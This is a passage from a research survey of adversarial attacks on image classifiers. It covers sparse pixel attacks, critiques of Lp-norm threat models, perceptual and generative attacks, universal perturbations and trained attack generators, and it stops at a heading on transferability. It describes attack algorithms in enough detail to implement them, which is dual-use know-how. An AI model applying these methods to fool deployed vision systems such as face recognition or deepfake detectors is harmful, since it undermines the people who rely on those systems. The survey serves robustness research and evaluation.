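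L1 is a natural substitute because its linear solution concentrates the change in few places, but it is not a reliable one. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared an L1 version of Auto-PGD with an attack run at p = 1.01. The L1 attack looked sparser on one measure, but it changed more values on most models.

**JSMA**, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack that Papernot and colleagues used to test distillation, selects pixels to change two at a time. For every pair, it calculates α, the effect on the target logit of increasing both pixels, and β, the effect on the sum of the other logits. It considers only pairs with α > 0 and β < 0, and picks the one with the largest −αβ. For example, a pair that adds 3 to the target and subtracts 2 from the rest scores 6, while a pair that adds 5 to the target and 1 to the rest is excluded. The attack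 sets the chosen pixels to an extreme value and repeats the process. An MNIST image has about 307,000 pixel pairs, but an ImageNet image has tens of billions, too many for Carlini and Wagner to run the attack. On MNIST, JSMA changed at least 45 pixels on average for random targets, compared with 16 for their L0 attack.

The **one-pixel attack** changes a single pixel, the sparsest perturbation possible. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) used differential evolution, which needs only the network's output probabilities. Each candidate is a pixel's position and its new color. The algorithm creates new candidates by adding the scaled difference between two existing ones to a third, and keeps a new candidate if it does better than the one it would replace.

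Altering one pixel changed the label of 68.36% of images from the Kaggle version of CIFAR-10 and 16.04% of ImageNet images. Small images make this easier, since one pixel is about 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 image but only about 0.002% of the input to AlexNet, the ImageNet network. But the gap between these two success rates probably exaggerates the effect of image size. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) lists success rates of only 22.6% to 35.2% for three networks on the original CIFAR-10 data, in a more limited attack setting. On ImageNet, the average confidence in the wrong label was only 22.91%, so many of these images may already have been close to a decision boundary. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) used a stricter definition of success that excluded images the network had misclassified before the attack.

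SparseFool, by Apostolos Modas and colleagues, uses DeepFool to find a nearby decision boundary and treats it as flat. It then changes the most influential input value first, moving to the next when that value reaches its limit. The method is fast but often misses small perturbations. In Croce and Hein's L1 tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, classifiers had an average robust accuracy of 64.5% against SparseFool, compared with 29.5% against FAB.

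Two later attacks deal with the counting problem in opposite ways. σ-zero replaces the count with a smooth function that gradient descent can handle:

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

σ-zero uses a smoothed count of the changed values. With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09, so the gradient can push small changes towards zero. The attack then removes the smallest ones. In AttackBench, it scored 98.4% on CIFAR-10, where FMN came second with 85.3%, and 99.8% on ImageNet. The benchmark's "best possible" curve is probably less reliable for L0 than for other norms, because the L0 test included only six implementations and some of AttackBench's authors also developed σ-zero. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses another smoothed count, which can apply to single values, whole pixels or groups of pixels.

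Sparse-RS doesn't use gradients. It tries random pixels and colors and keeps the changes that help. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) describes it as slow where gradients are informative. The standard test for sparse attacks combines it with two gradient attacks because none of the three is reliable alone. The paper proposes a single attack that uses gradients to suggest pixels and the loss to decide whether to keep them. It also finds that gradients are often much better at showing which changed pixels contribute little than at predicting which new ones will help. This may partly explain why Carlini and Wagner did better by removing pixels than JSMA did by adding them.

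### What a minimum distance can and cannot show

A minimum-distance attack gives a model's robust accuracy at every budget, so it can show when the ranking of two models reverses as the budget grows. Suppose fooling model A takes a perturbation of 0.4 on every image, while fooling model B takes 0.1 on half the images and 2.0 on the other half. At a budget of 0.3, A has a robust accuracy of 100% and B has 50%. At 0.5, A falls to 0% while B stays at 50%.

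Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) tested real defenses in *Adversarial Frontiers* and found that 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ranking when the L2 budget varied. They propose ranking models by the area under the whole curve. This avoids choosing one ε, but models also score higher for resisting perturbations large enough to change what a picture shows.

An average distance can mislead if it excludes images on which the attack failed. In one MNIST test by Rony and colleagues, a 100-step version of the Carlini–Wagner attack had an average distance of 2.61 for the hardest targets, almost the same as the full version's 2.54. But the 100-step version succeeded on only 31.7% of images, while the full version succeeded on all of them.

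The distance an attack finds is only an upper bound on the true minimum, since a closer adversarial example may exist. Rony and colleagues ran three attacks on the adversarially trained MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues and took the smallest perturbation found for each image.

| Attack | Median L2 distance | Accuracy at a budget of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 5.29 | 93.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 2.11 | 73.0% |
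| DDN | 1.90 | 69.9% |
| Best of the three | 1.83 | 67.3% |

A tester who used only DeepFool would have overestimated the accuracy by at least 26 points. A fourth attack could lower the last row further. Scionis and colleagues therefore combine several attacks and divide a fixed number of passes among them. With 12,000 passes, their combinations matched or beat AutoAttack over the whole range of budgets on 10 of 13 new models under L∞, 12 under L2 and all 13 under L1. They had to estimate AutoAttack's curves from ten budgets per model, so small differences are uncertain.

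Finding the smallest adversarial perturbation is NP-hard for neural networks. Exact solvers exist for ReLU networks, but Croce and Hein note that they are too slow for the large networks in common use, so the gap between the best-known perturbations and the smallest possible ones is usually unknown.

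## Does a small Lp distance capture what an attacker can do?

The attacks in the last two sections either stay within an Lp budget or look for the smallest Lp distance. Robust accuracy at 8/255 describes a model's security only if real attackers stay within that budget and changes that small never alter what the picture shows. Critics have challenged both assumptions.

### The case for Lp balls

An Lp ball is the set of all inputs within distance ε of an original. The distance takes one line of code to compute, so two laboratories that report robust accuracy at the same ε have assumed the same attacker, and a leaderboard can rank their models. The definition is also simple enough that, for some models, researchers can prove that no input in the ball changes the model's answer. Nobody can prove this for the set of all images that still look like a dog.

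The ball also lets researchers label altered images without asking people to label millions of them, which would be impractical. If changes smaller than ε never alter the class, every image in the ball has the same label as the original. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call this label propagation. They add that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended Lp attacks as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped its solution would carry over to harder problems.

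Some Lp norms capture what an attacker can do better than others. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, compared pairs of MNIST digits and found a 7 and a 9 only 3.21 apart in L2. Moving all 784 pixels of a digit 0.3 towards grey only lowers the contrast, but the L2 distance is 8.4. Under L∞, the different digits are farther apart (0.996) than the two versions of the same digit (0.3), as they should be. Goodfellow notes that L0 and L1 can work better in other examples. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) traces the choice of L∞ to digital rounding, since a camera cannot record changes smaller than one brightness step. It calls this choice reasonable but arbitrary, because viewers also notice how many pixels have changed.

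The best argument for using Lp balls is that if changing each pixel value by one step makes a classifier label a panda as a gibbon, the classifier has a fault, whether or not anyone exploits it.

### Which attackers are limited this way?

Gilmer and colleagues looked for real systems whose attackers would have to stay inside a small ball. They sorted attackers by what they are free to submit:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
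|---|---|
| A given image with changes nobody can detect | None found |
| A given image with any changes that keep its content | A pirated boxing match that must evade copyright matching but stay watchable |
| Any input that looks real | A disguise that gets a banned person past face recognition and human guards |
| Any input that carries a required payload | Spam or malware |
| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

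Subtlety can help an attacker, for instance by delaying discovery, but none of these attacks depended on it. Researchers often justified studying small perturbations with the example of a stop sign altered to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues reply that a vandal could knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no expertise and works in any light.

An attacker who can choose the starting image may not need to perturb it. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary images until the model gets one wrong. Defenses that lower accuracy on unaltered images make this easier. The most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench misclassifies 6.3% of unaltered test images, so the attacker would need about 16 tries on average. Gilmer and colleagues also reprint a comparison in which one defended model was preferable to an ordinary one only if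 attackers of the assumed kind were present at least 7.1% of the time.

They then attacked Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model, which had withstood every attack within its L∞ budget of 0.3. Their attack changed the background freely but left alone every pixel within two steps of a bright one. Robust accuracy fell to 0%, although every digit remained readable. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also worked, after a median of six queries. Training with a larger L∞ budget would not solve this, because an L∞ ball big enough to include the altered backgrounds would also include digits of other classes.

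Goodfellow, a co-author, disagrees with the paper's suggestion that a model with more errors should be easier to attack. He argues that an attacker cares more about whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. FGSM finds an error on most undefended models in one step, even though the points it reaches have zero volume in the input space. His argument is a good reason to fix errors inside the Lp ball, but it doesn't show that fixing them stops an attacker who can make changes outside it.

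### Does distance match what people see?

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) ask whether a small Lp distance is *necessary* for similarity, meaning that all similar-looking images are close, and whether it is *sufficient*, meaning that all close images look similar.

A slight rotation or shift can move an image a large Lp distance from the original without making its subject look different. Sharif and colleagues measured two CIFAR-10 images that other researchers had rotated or shifted until a network misclassified them. The animals looked the same as before, but at least 3,010 of the 3,072 color values had changed, and the L2 distance was at least 15.8.

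To test whether a small Lp distance is sufficient for two images to look alike to people, researchers asked 399 people to label images from ten classes. One group saw the originals, another saw images altered to fool only a network, and a third saw images altered to fool people as well. For L0, a researcher edited digits by hand. For the other norms, gradient attacks made the image's structure more or less like the original's.

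| Distance from the original | Accuracy on originals | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, under 5% of pixels on average (MNIST) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ of 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The L0 result is the most damaging, because the misleading digits had no more changed pixels than the ordinary attack needed. The CIFAR-10 results are less relevant to current practice, because their budgets are 12 times the usual 0.5 and about 3 times the usual 8/255. People may well see the same object at the usual budgets.

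In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), 20 observers largely agreed with each other about which altered images were closest to an original, but disagreed with the ranking by L1 distance. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) tested whether several measures could predict when people first notice a change. None matched human judgments well, though the rarely used L3 norm came closest. One reason is that Lp norms treat all pixels alike, while viewers care more about edges and prominent regions, as *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out.

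### When the true label changes but the answer does not

A perturbation can also change what an image shows without changing the model's prediction. The result is called an invariance-based adversarial example because the model is invariant to a change that should alter its prediction.

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built such images with an invertible network, whose exact input can be recovered from its output. The network outputs the logits and a much longer list of numbers that the classifier ignores. The attack joins the logits of one image to the ignored numbers of another and runs the network in reverse. The resulting picture looks like the second image but has exactly the logits of the first. The network's ImageNet error was 29.5%, similar to some standard networks, and a gradient attack produced nearly the same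 effect on an ordinary ResNet. Jacobsen and colleagues blame the cross-entropy loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using all of it.

These changes had no size limit. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reported similar examples *inside* the Lp ball, and found that robust classifiers were more vulnerable to them than undefended ones. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, developed the attack on MNIST:

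1. Take training digits of other classes, and rotate and shift each one slightly to line it up with the original.
2. Choose the one closest to the original under the norm.
3. Move the original towards it within the budget. For L0, group the differing pixels into clusters and copy only the clusters needed to change the digit.

Forty people labeled the altered images. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. The L0 attack succeeded on 55 of 100 images and changed about 26 pixels on average in those cases. With L∞ changes limited to 0.4, the automated attack succeeded on 37% of images, and a researcher editing digits by hand succeeded on 88%.

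On the images that people relabeled, an ordinary network gave the new label 80% of the time for L0 and 51% for L∞ at 0.4. Five robust models gave it 27% to 58% of the time for L0 and 8% to 27% for L∞. The ordinary network did better than every robust model in each test, though the samples are small and some of the models were tested on larger changes than they were designed for.

One model was mathematically proven to keep the correct label on at least 87% of test images under any L∞ change up to 0.4. On Tramèr and colleagues' 100 automated examples, it gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the human label only 63% of the time. On the handmade examples, it matched the human label 12% of the time. The proof was valid, but it guaranteed the original label even for changes that made people see a different digit.

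Making a classifier robust to every change within a fixed Lp distance can cause errors. Suppose a change of size 0.35 turns an image of a 3 into a 5, while a harmless change to the background has size 0.6. A model that is robust up to 0.6 handles the altered background but must also call the 5 a 3. Reducing the limit to 0.3 removes that requirement, but the model may then fail on the altered background, so no single limit rules out both errors.

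A better distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Under such a distance, images of the same class would always be closer together than images of different classes. Someone could then classify every image correctly by keeping one labeled example per class and giving each new image the label of the nearest example.

Excessive robustness does not show up in ordinary test accuracy because MNIST digits are centered and tidy, and few have the in-between shapes that would expose it. Adding small rotations and shifts during training brought the models' predictions closer to human labels, but models trained for large perturbation budgets still did worse than an undefended model.

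The evidence of harm comes mainly from MNIST, where researchers use budgets of 0.3 or 0.4. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues warn about defenses that aim for robustness at 32/255, a budget large enough to turn an image of one class into an image of another. This is four times the usual 8/255, so the result is a stronger argument against raising the budget than against testing at the usual one. However, MNIST models trained with budgets below 0.1 were more vulnerable to the invariance attack than undefended models, so a small budget does not rule out the problem.

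### Small perturbations can sway people

Perturbations made for machines can also affect human viewers. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues (2018) attacked a group of image networks at once, adding a first layer that imitated the blurring of the human eye. People saw each altered image for less than a tenth of a second and chose between two classes. The perturbations pushed their choices towards the attackers' target. The study used the same perturbations turned upside down to control for general loss of image quality. The perturbation limit was 32/255, which Sharif and colleagues point out is larger than attackers commonly use.

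Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit and used changes as small as 2/255. Participants compared two altered versions of a picture and answered questions such as which looked more like a cat, even when the picture showed nothing like a cat. They chose the version perturbed towards "cat" more often than chance. But the effect was a slight bias in a forced choice, and people did not mistake the object for a cat, so it does not undermine the assumption that tiny changes leave the true label intact.

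### Moving pixels and changing colors

Logan Engstrom and colleagues attacked classifiers by rotating images up to 30 degrees and shifting them by about a tenth of their width. They had only three numbers to choose (the angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts), so they could try a grid of combinations, which worked better than following the gradient. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from over 90% to under 10%. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that models hardened against L∞ attacks remain vulnerable to such changes.

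**Flow fields.** Chaowei Xiao and colleagues (2018) let each pixel move separately. The attack gives every pixel p a small displacement (Δuₚ, Δvₚ) and fills in its new value by interpolating between nearby pixels of the original. It then minimizes:

L_adv + τ Σ √((Δuₚ − Δu_q)² + (Δvₚ − Δv_q)²)

L_adv falls as the classifier's output moves towards the wrong label. The sum runs over neighboring pixels p and q, and τ sets its weight. Moving the whole picture by one pixel adds nothing to the sum, but moving neighboring pixels far apart adds a lot, so the search favors smooth distortions. Xiao and colleagues used L-BFGS to find them.

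**Colors and edges.** Equal changes in red, green and blue values can look very different. In *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations*, Bassett, Graves and Reilly (2020) changed one channel of a pure blue background by 0.2. They measured the change in CIELAB, a color system designed so that distances match perceived differences, and it was 3, 17 or 77, depending on the example. Their attack converts the image to CIELAB and moves each pixel a fixed distance α along its own gradient. An edge-aware version multiplies α by the local edge strength, a number from 0 to 1, so smooth areas such as sky hardly change.

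With ten steps towards the label "coffee mug", the color attack fooled an ImageNet network on all 100 test images, and the version with edges fooled it on 91. The combined attack also reduced a deepfake detector's average precision, a score with a maximum of 1, from 0.98 to 0.37. Bassett and colleagues conclude that people would find these changes harder to see, but they tested this with software that predicts image-quality ratings, so the claim still needs a human study.

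Semantic attacks change a property that people would describe in words, such as hue or brightness, and the attacker may not try to hide the change. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a photographic negative, which can fool a classifier that was not trained on negatives.

### Can a perceptual distance replace the norm?

Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proposed still limiting the distance between the original and altered images, but measuring it with a neural network. The measure, LPIPS, compares the network's internal activations on the two images. Their attack raises the classifier's loss and uses either projection or a penalty to keep this distance below the limit. Models trained against the attack also became more robust to L2, L∞, spatial and color attacks that were not used in training.

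But perceptual measures also make errors. SSIM is an older score that compares local patterns and gives identical images a 1. In Sharif and colleagues' tests, a picture of a horse and a slightly rotated copy scored 0.36, while two pictures of different animals scored 0.89. Measures based on neural networks can also be attacked. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) used sets of three images, a reference and two distorted versions, for which every human judge had agreed which version was closer to the reference. Hardly visible perturbations could reverse a metric's choice. An attacker limited by such a metric can therefore exploit the metric as well as the classifier.

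### Attacks without a distance limit

A generative model can create an image from scratch, so there is no original to measure a distance from. Yang Song and colleagues (2018) used a generator that turns random numbers into an image of a requested class. They searched over those numbers, staying near a random starting point, until the attacked classifier gave a wrong label while a second classifier still recognized the requested class. Human labelers then checked the images. The attack succeeded against adversarially trained models and models with proofs of Lp robustness, since neither defense covers images this far from the data.

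In the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples contest, proposed by Tom Brown and colleagues in 2018, defenders had to build a model that could tell birds from bicycles. Attackers could submit any image that human judges agreed was clearly one or the other, with no limit on Lp distance. The model could decline to answer on some inputs, but one confident mistake would count as breaking it. The organizers planned a warm-up against fixed attacks before letting attackers submit their own images.

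*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) compresses an image with the encoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion, alters the compressed version to raise a surrogate classifier's loss, and decodes the result. The attack penalizes pixel changes above 16/255 but does not forbid them. It averages the loss over random resizing and cropping, and regularly smooths the changes. Examples made on one network fooled eight others 88.7% of the time on average.

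Eight people then saw images one at a time and judged whether each was original or modified. They called 91.5% of clean images original, but only 19.0% of the attacked ones. For a rival diffusion attack the figure was 57.0%, but that attack transferred far less often. Shaar and colleagues describe the study as small, but the gap between clean images and those from their own attack is large enough to show that viewers could usually spot the changes.

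Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, add a second object, the "carrier", to the background of a picture. The image generator FLUX then partly reconstructs the scene while a classifier's gradient steers it towards a target label. Each steering step has a fixed total length, so any change to the carrier leaves less for the main subject. For example, if the main subject is a teapot and the gradient has length 3 on the teapot, 4 on the carrier and zero elsewhere, the teapot receives three-fifths of the step.

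For each of 5,400 attacked images, three annotators chose the primary subject from four labels: the real subject, the attacker's target and two distractors. The majority chose the real subject for all but two images, so people still recognize the subject. The annotators did not judge whether the images looked altered.

In a third of these images, the carrier belonged to the target class, such as a castle behind a teapot when the target label was "castle", so the target label was arguably correct for part of the picture. With carriers from other classes, the two methods that start from a finished picture still fooled the attacked network at least 95% of the time. On other networks, the target reached the top five labels in only 3.0% to 7.2% of cases with these carriers, compared with 34% to 52% when the carrier belonged to the target class.

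## Can one perturbation, or one trained generator, fool a classifier on most inputs?

The gradient attacks in earlier sections run a new search for every image. An attacker can instead search once and reuse the result, either as a fixed perturbation added to every image or as a small model that turns any image into an adversarial example in one pass.

### One perturbation for every image

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single δ within a budget ε that changes the label of most images. Their algorithm works through a set of training images:

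1. Start with δ = 0.
2. Take the next image x. If adding δ already changes its label, skip it.
3. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra step that changes the label of x + δ, and add that step to δ.
4. Project δ back into the budget.
5. Keep going through the set until δ changes the label of a chosen share of the images.

Suppose δ has two values, image A changes label when δ₁ reaches 2, and image B changes label when δ₁ + δ₂ reaches 3. The algorithm first adds (2, 0) to change A's label. The sum is then 1 below B's threshold, so the algorithm adds (0.5, 0.5), and the total, (2.5, 0.5), changes both labels. Its length is 2.55, while the shortest perturbations for A and B separately have lengths 2 and 2.12. The algorithm makes several passes because a step for one image can also undo the effect on another.

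The researchers built perturbations from 10,000 ImageNet training images, about ten per class, and tested them on 50,000 others. They measured the fooling rate, the share of all images whose predicted label changes, including images the network had already misclassified. The L∞ budget was 10 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, and the L2 budget was 2,000, about 4% of the L2 norm of an average image.

| Network | Fooling rate, L∞ | Fooling rate, L2 | The L∞ perturbation on the other five networks |
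|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 87.0% | 42.1–71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 85.6% | 39.9–74.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 88.5% | 45.5–50.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 82.0% | 39.2–46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 90.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 84.5% | 53.6–73.5% |

A perturbation built from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images. But using one perturbation for all images requires a much larger change to each image than using a separate perturbation for each. DeepFool's separate perturbations for CaffeNet averaged 0.27% of the image's length. The universal one was about 15 times as long and still failed on one image in seven.

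Retraining helped only a little. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained VGG-F further on images with perturbations drawn from a pool of ten, then computed a new perturbation for the retrained network. The fooling rate fell from 93.7% to 76.2%, but was 80.0% after a second round.

Parekh (2026), in *CaptionFool*, applied the idea to BLIP, a transformer model that captions images. The attack rewrites the same 7 of 577 patches in every image, and made BLIP produce a chosen caption for 94% to 96% of images. Parekh built the patches from 20 photographs and tested each target caption on sets of only 50 images, so the exact rates are uncertain. The attack concentrates its changes in a few patches instead of keeping every pixel change small.

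### Why does the same direction work for so many images?

A linear classifier with two classes has one flat boundary, so the same direction leads towards it from every image on one side. A single perturbation can therefore fool the classifier on all images of one class, though it pushes images of the other class further from the boundary.

The parts of a deep network's curved boundary may be related. The smallest perturbation that changes an image's classification is perpendicular to the nearest piece of boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed these perturbations for many images on CaffeNet and found that they lie mostly in a small set of shared directions. If the perturbations were unrelated, a universal perturbation would need a length of about 20,000, the same as random noise, instead of 2,000. At a length of 2,000, random noise fooled the network on 10% of images, a random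 mixture of the 100 main shared directions on 38%, and the algorithm's perturbation on 85%.

The gap between 38% and 85% suggests that the directions of the boundary are only part of the explanation. In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017), the same group added curvature to the explanation. If the boundary curls around an image along some direction, a shorter step in that direction crosses it. The researchers proved that small universal perturbations exist whenever many images share such directions. They then measured the curvature near 100 CIFAR-10 images and drew random mixtures of the most curved directions. These mixtures fooled a small network, LeNet, on nearly 85% of new images. The original algorithm needed at least 2,000 training images to fool about as many. The result also explains why retraining failed, since a network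 that resists ten perturbations remains exposed to other mixtures of the same directions.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, argue that a universal perturbation contains strong features of some class and that the photograph it is added to acts like noise. This explanation doesn't rely on decision boundaries. To test it, they gave VGG-19 a photograph, a universal perturbation aimed at the class "sea lion", and the sum of the two, and compared all 1,000 logits. The sum's logits had almost no correlation with the photograph's and a much higher correlation with the perturbation's. When they used a PGD perturbation made for that one photograph, the sum's logits correlated more with the photograph's, even though the network misclassified the sum.

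If photographs act only as noise when a perturbation is trained, it should not matter which ones the attacker uses. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained targeted perturbations on three photo collections other than ImageNet. Against GoogLeNet, these produced the target label on 58.9% to 60.0% of ImageNet images, compared with 59.9% for perturbations trained on ImageNet. However, training on plain white images or random noise worked less well, so photographs must contribute something that ordinary noise does not.

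The labels that networks give to the altered images also fit the feature account. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked GoogLeNet without choosing a target, most images received one of a few dominant labels. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) found that targeted universal perturbations, when magnified, contain recognizable patterns such as dog and cat heads or the outlines of cars. The most recognizable patches were also the most effective on their own. Universal perturbations kept some of their effect when shifted sideways, but perturbations made for single images did no better than chance when shifted by more than eight pixels.

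But these features are of limited use for recognizing real objects. Park and colleagues added perturbations aimed at random classes to a set of images, relabeled each image with its target class, and trained a new network on these images. The perturbations were the only link between images and labels. The new network classified 74.5% of ordinary test images correctly when trained with perturbations made for single images, but only 23.2% when trained with universal ones (chance is 10%). Universal perturbations also transferred less well to other networks.

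The two explanations are compatible, because curvature explains how small the perturbation can be and the class feature explains which label the network outputs. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, moved images along the shared curved directions and tracked the class scores. Directions in which the boundary curves around the images pushed almost any image towards one particular class, while directions with the opposite curvature pushed images away from it. In one network, adding a faint diamond pattern caused a deer, and most other images, to be classified as a frog. They also found that the networks rely on these directions to classify ordinary images, so suppressing them as a defense lowers accuracy.

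### Training a network to attack

A universal perturbation ignores the image it goes onto. Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained a second network g to produce a different adversarial example for each image. For a classifier f and target class t, training minimizes the following sum over many images:

β·L2(g(x), x) + L2(f(g(x)), r(f(x), t))

The first term keeps the new image close to the original. The second pulls the classifier's output towards a chosen list of probabilities, r. To build r, the attacker sets the target's probability to α times the current highest, leaves the others unchanged and rescales the list to sum to 1. With α = 1.5, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.36, 0.10 and 0.54 when the third class is the target. Keeping the other classes in order reduces how much the image has to change.

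On MNIST, three designs of attack network reached average success rates of 62% to 69% with β = 0.01 and 89% to 96% with β = 0.001, though the digits were visibly more distorted at the lower value. The attacks were specific to the classifier they were trained against. One attack network succeeded on 82.5% of images against its own classifier but on only 15.7% against a classifier of identical design with different starting weights. Training against three classifiers at once raised the success rate on two unseen classifiers to between 35% and 70%.

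Baluja and Fischer trained one of their ImageNet networks to alter pictures so that a classifier would label them as soccer balls. The network learned to add nearly the same faint ball to every picture, which is in effect a universal perturbation, although its training did not require one.

Omid Poursaeed and colleagues (2018) trained generators to produce perturbations that fool classifiers. In the universal version, the generator turns a fixed pattern of random noise into one perturbation for all images. According to Zhang and colleagues, this fooled VGG-16 on 83.7% of images, compared with 78.3% for the original algorithm. Zhang and colleagues reached 94.3% by applying ordinary gradient steps, averaged over batches of images, directly to the perturbation, so an attacker who wants only one perturbation doesn't need a generator.

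### AdvGAN

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, added a third network to the generator and the classifier. This discriminator learns to tell altered images from real ones while the generator learns to fool it. The generator G outputs a perturbation G(x) and minimizes a loss with three parts:

L = L_adv + α·L_GAN + β·L_hinge

- L_adv falls as the classifier's answer moves towards the target class.
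- L_GAN falls as the discriminator mistakes altered images for real ones.
- L_hinge is the average of max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c), so it penalizes only perturbations longer than c.

On MNIST, the full loss gave a success rate of 98.3%. Removing the discriminator lowered it to 91.1%, and also replacing the hinge with a plain penalty on length lowered it to 86.2%. On 100 ImageNet-style photographs, AdvGAN succeeded every time with an L∞ budget of 0.01. People asked to pick the more realistic image of each pair chose the altered one 49.4% of the time, about what guessing would give. The discriminator may have contributed little to this result, since changes that small are hard to see whatever method produces them.

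To attack a classifier without access to its gradients, Xiao and colleagues trained a surrogate to copy its outputs. With a surrogate trained once on ordinary images, their generator, AdvGAN, fooled a CIFAR-10 ResNet 10.3% of the time. When they kept updating the surrogate with the ResNet's outputs on the generator's latest images, the success rate rose to 78.5%.

Muzammal Naseer and colleagues (2019) showed that even generators trained on paintings, cartoons or medical scans could alter ordinary photographs so that ImageNet classifiers mislabeled them. Their loss compares the classifier's outputs on the original and altered images, so it rewards the generator for changing the output whatever the picture shows.

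### A filter with 27 weights

Baluja and Fischer's attack networks have between 3.4 and 233.7 million parameters. Warnecke and Rieck (2026), in *Almost for Free*, replaced the network with a single convolutional filter, the basic tool of edge detection and blurring. A 3-by-3 filter k changes each pixel by a weighted sum of its own value and its eight neighbors' values, with nine weights for each color channel. The attacker chooses the weights by gradient descent to minimize:

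−Σ loss(x + x∗k) + λ‖k‖₂²

Here x∗k is the result of sliding the filter k over image x, and the loss measures how far the classifier's output moves from its original label. The weights of one such filter nearly cancel out, so it leaves flat areas almost unchanged and alters fine detail.

Warnecke and Rieck give two ranges for the success rate of 3-by-3 filters on three ImageNet networks, 30% to 80% in their abstract and 45% to 94% in their introduction. The filters also transferred well between networks. At the stronger of two settings, a filter made for one network was 69% to 102% as successful against another as the filter made for the target network. One label could again dominate, as when a larger 5-by-5 filter at the weaker setting led a ResNet to output "window screen" in 39% of successful attacks.

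But the perturbations are large, so random noise is an important comparison. The stronger setting allows a typical change of about 25 steps on the 256-step scale, whereas the L∞ perturbations in the table above never change a value by more than 10. Warnecke and Rieck acknowledge that some blurring is visible at this setting. An untrained standard edge-detection filter did no better than noise of the same size on two of the three networks. Training the filter roughly doubled its success on the ResNet and tripled it on the third network, Inception-V3, so the learned weights matter.

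Warnecke and Rieck propose the filter as a lower bound on the performance of untargeted attacks. An attack with millions of parameters should have to beat it at the same perturbation size to justify the extra parameters. They also call their result a lower bound on the *complexity* of such attacks, but it is an upper bound. The filter works with 27 weights, so an attacker needs at most 27 and may need fewer.

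### When is a one-pass attack worth it?

Xiao and colleagues report that AdvGAN produces 1,000 adversarial examples in under 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM and more than three hours for an optimization attack of the Carlini–Wagner type. These times exclude the generator's training. If training took an hour, AdvGAN would take less total time than the optimization attack after about 330 images, but it would need at least 60 million images to take less than FGSM. A 20-step PGD attack should take about 20 times as long as FGSM, so AdvGAN would break even with it at around three million images. Speed alone therefore rarely justifies training a generator when the attacker could run PGD.

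A better reason is that one-pass attacks do not need the model at the time of the attack. Someone who once had access to a classifier can keep producing adversarial examples after losing that access. A universal perturbation can be made before the attacker sees the image, which suits an attack on live video, where there may be no time to compute a gradient for each frame. The filter has a similar advantage on a device with little memory or computing power.

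An attacker who has the model and enough time will usually do better with an iterative attack. The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on every image in its original tests, with much smaller perturbations than a universal attack needs. However, on the adversarially trained MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, AdvGAN lowered accuracy to 88.93%, while the PGD attack in the same comparison lowered it only to 93.79%. Adding a trained generator to the iterative attacks can therefore help a tester find a model's worst case.

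## Why do adversarial examples transfer between models, and how do attackers use this?

An attacker who has never had access to a target model can make adversarial examples for a surrogate model and submit them to the target, hoping they transfer. In the first tests, by Szegedy and colleagues, the success rate varied greatly between pairs of models. Later researchers used larger perturbations and more kinds of models, and found that transfer is common but still very uneven.

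### Transfer between different kinds of model

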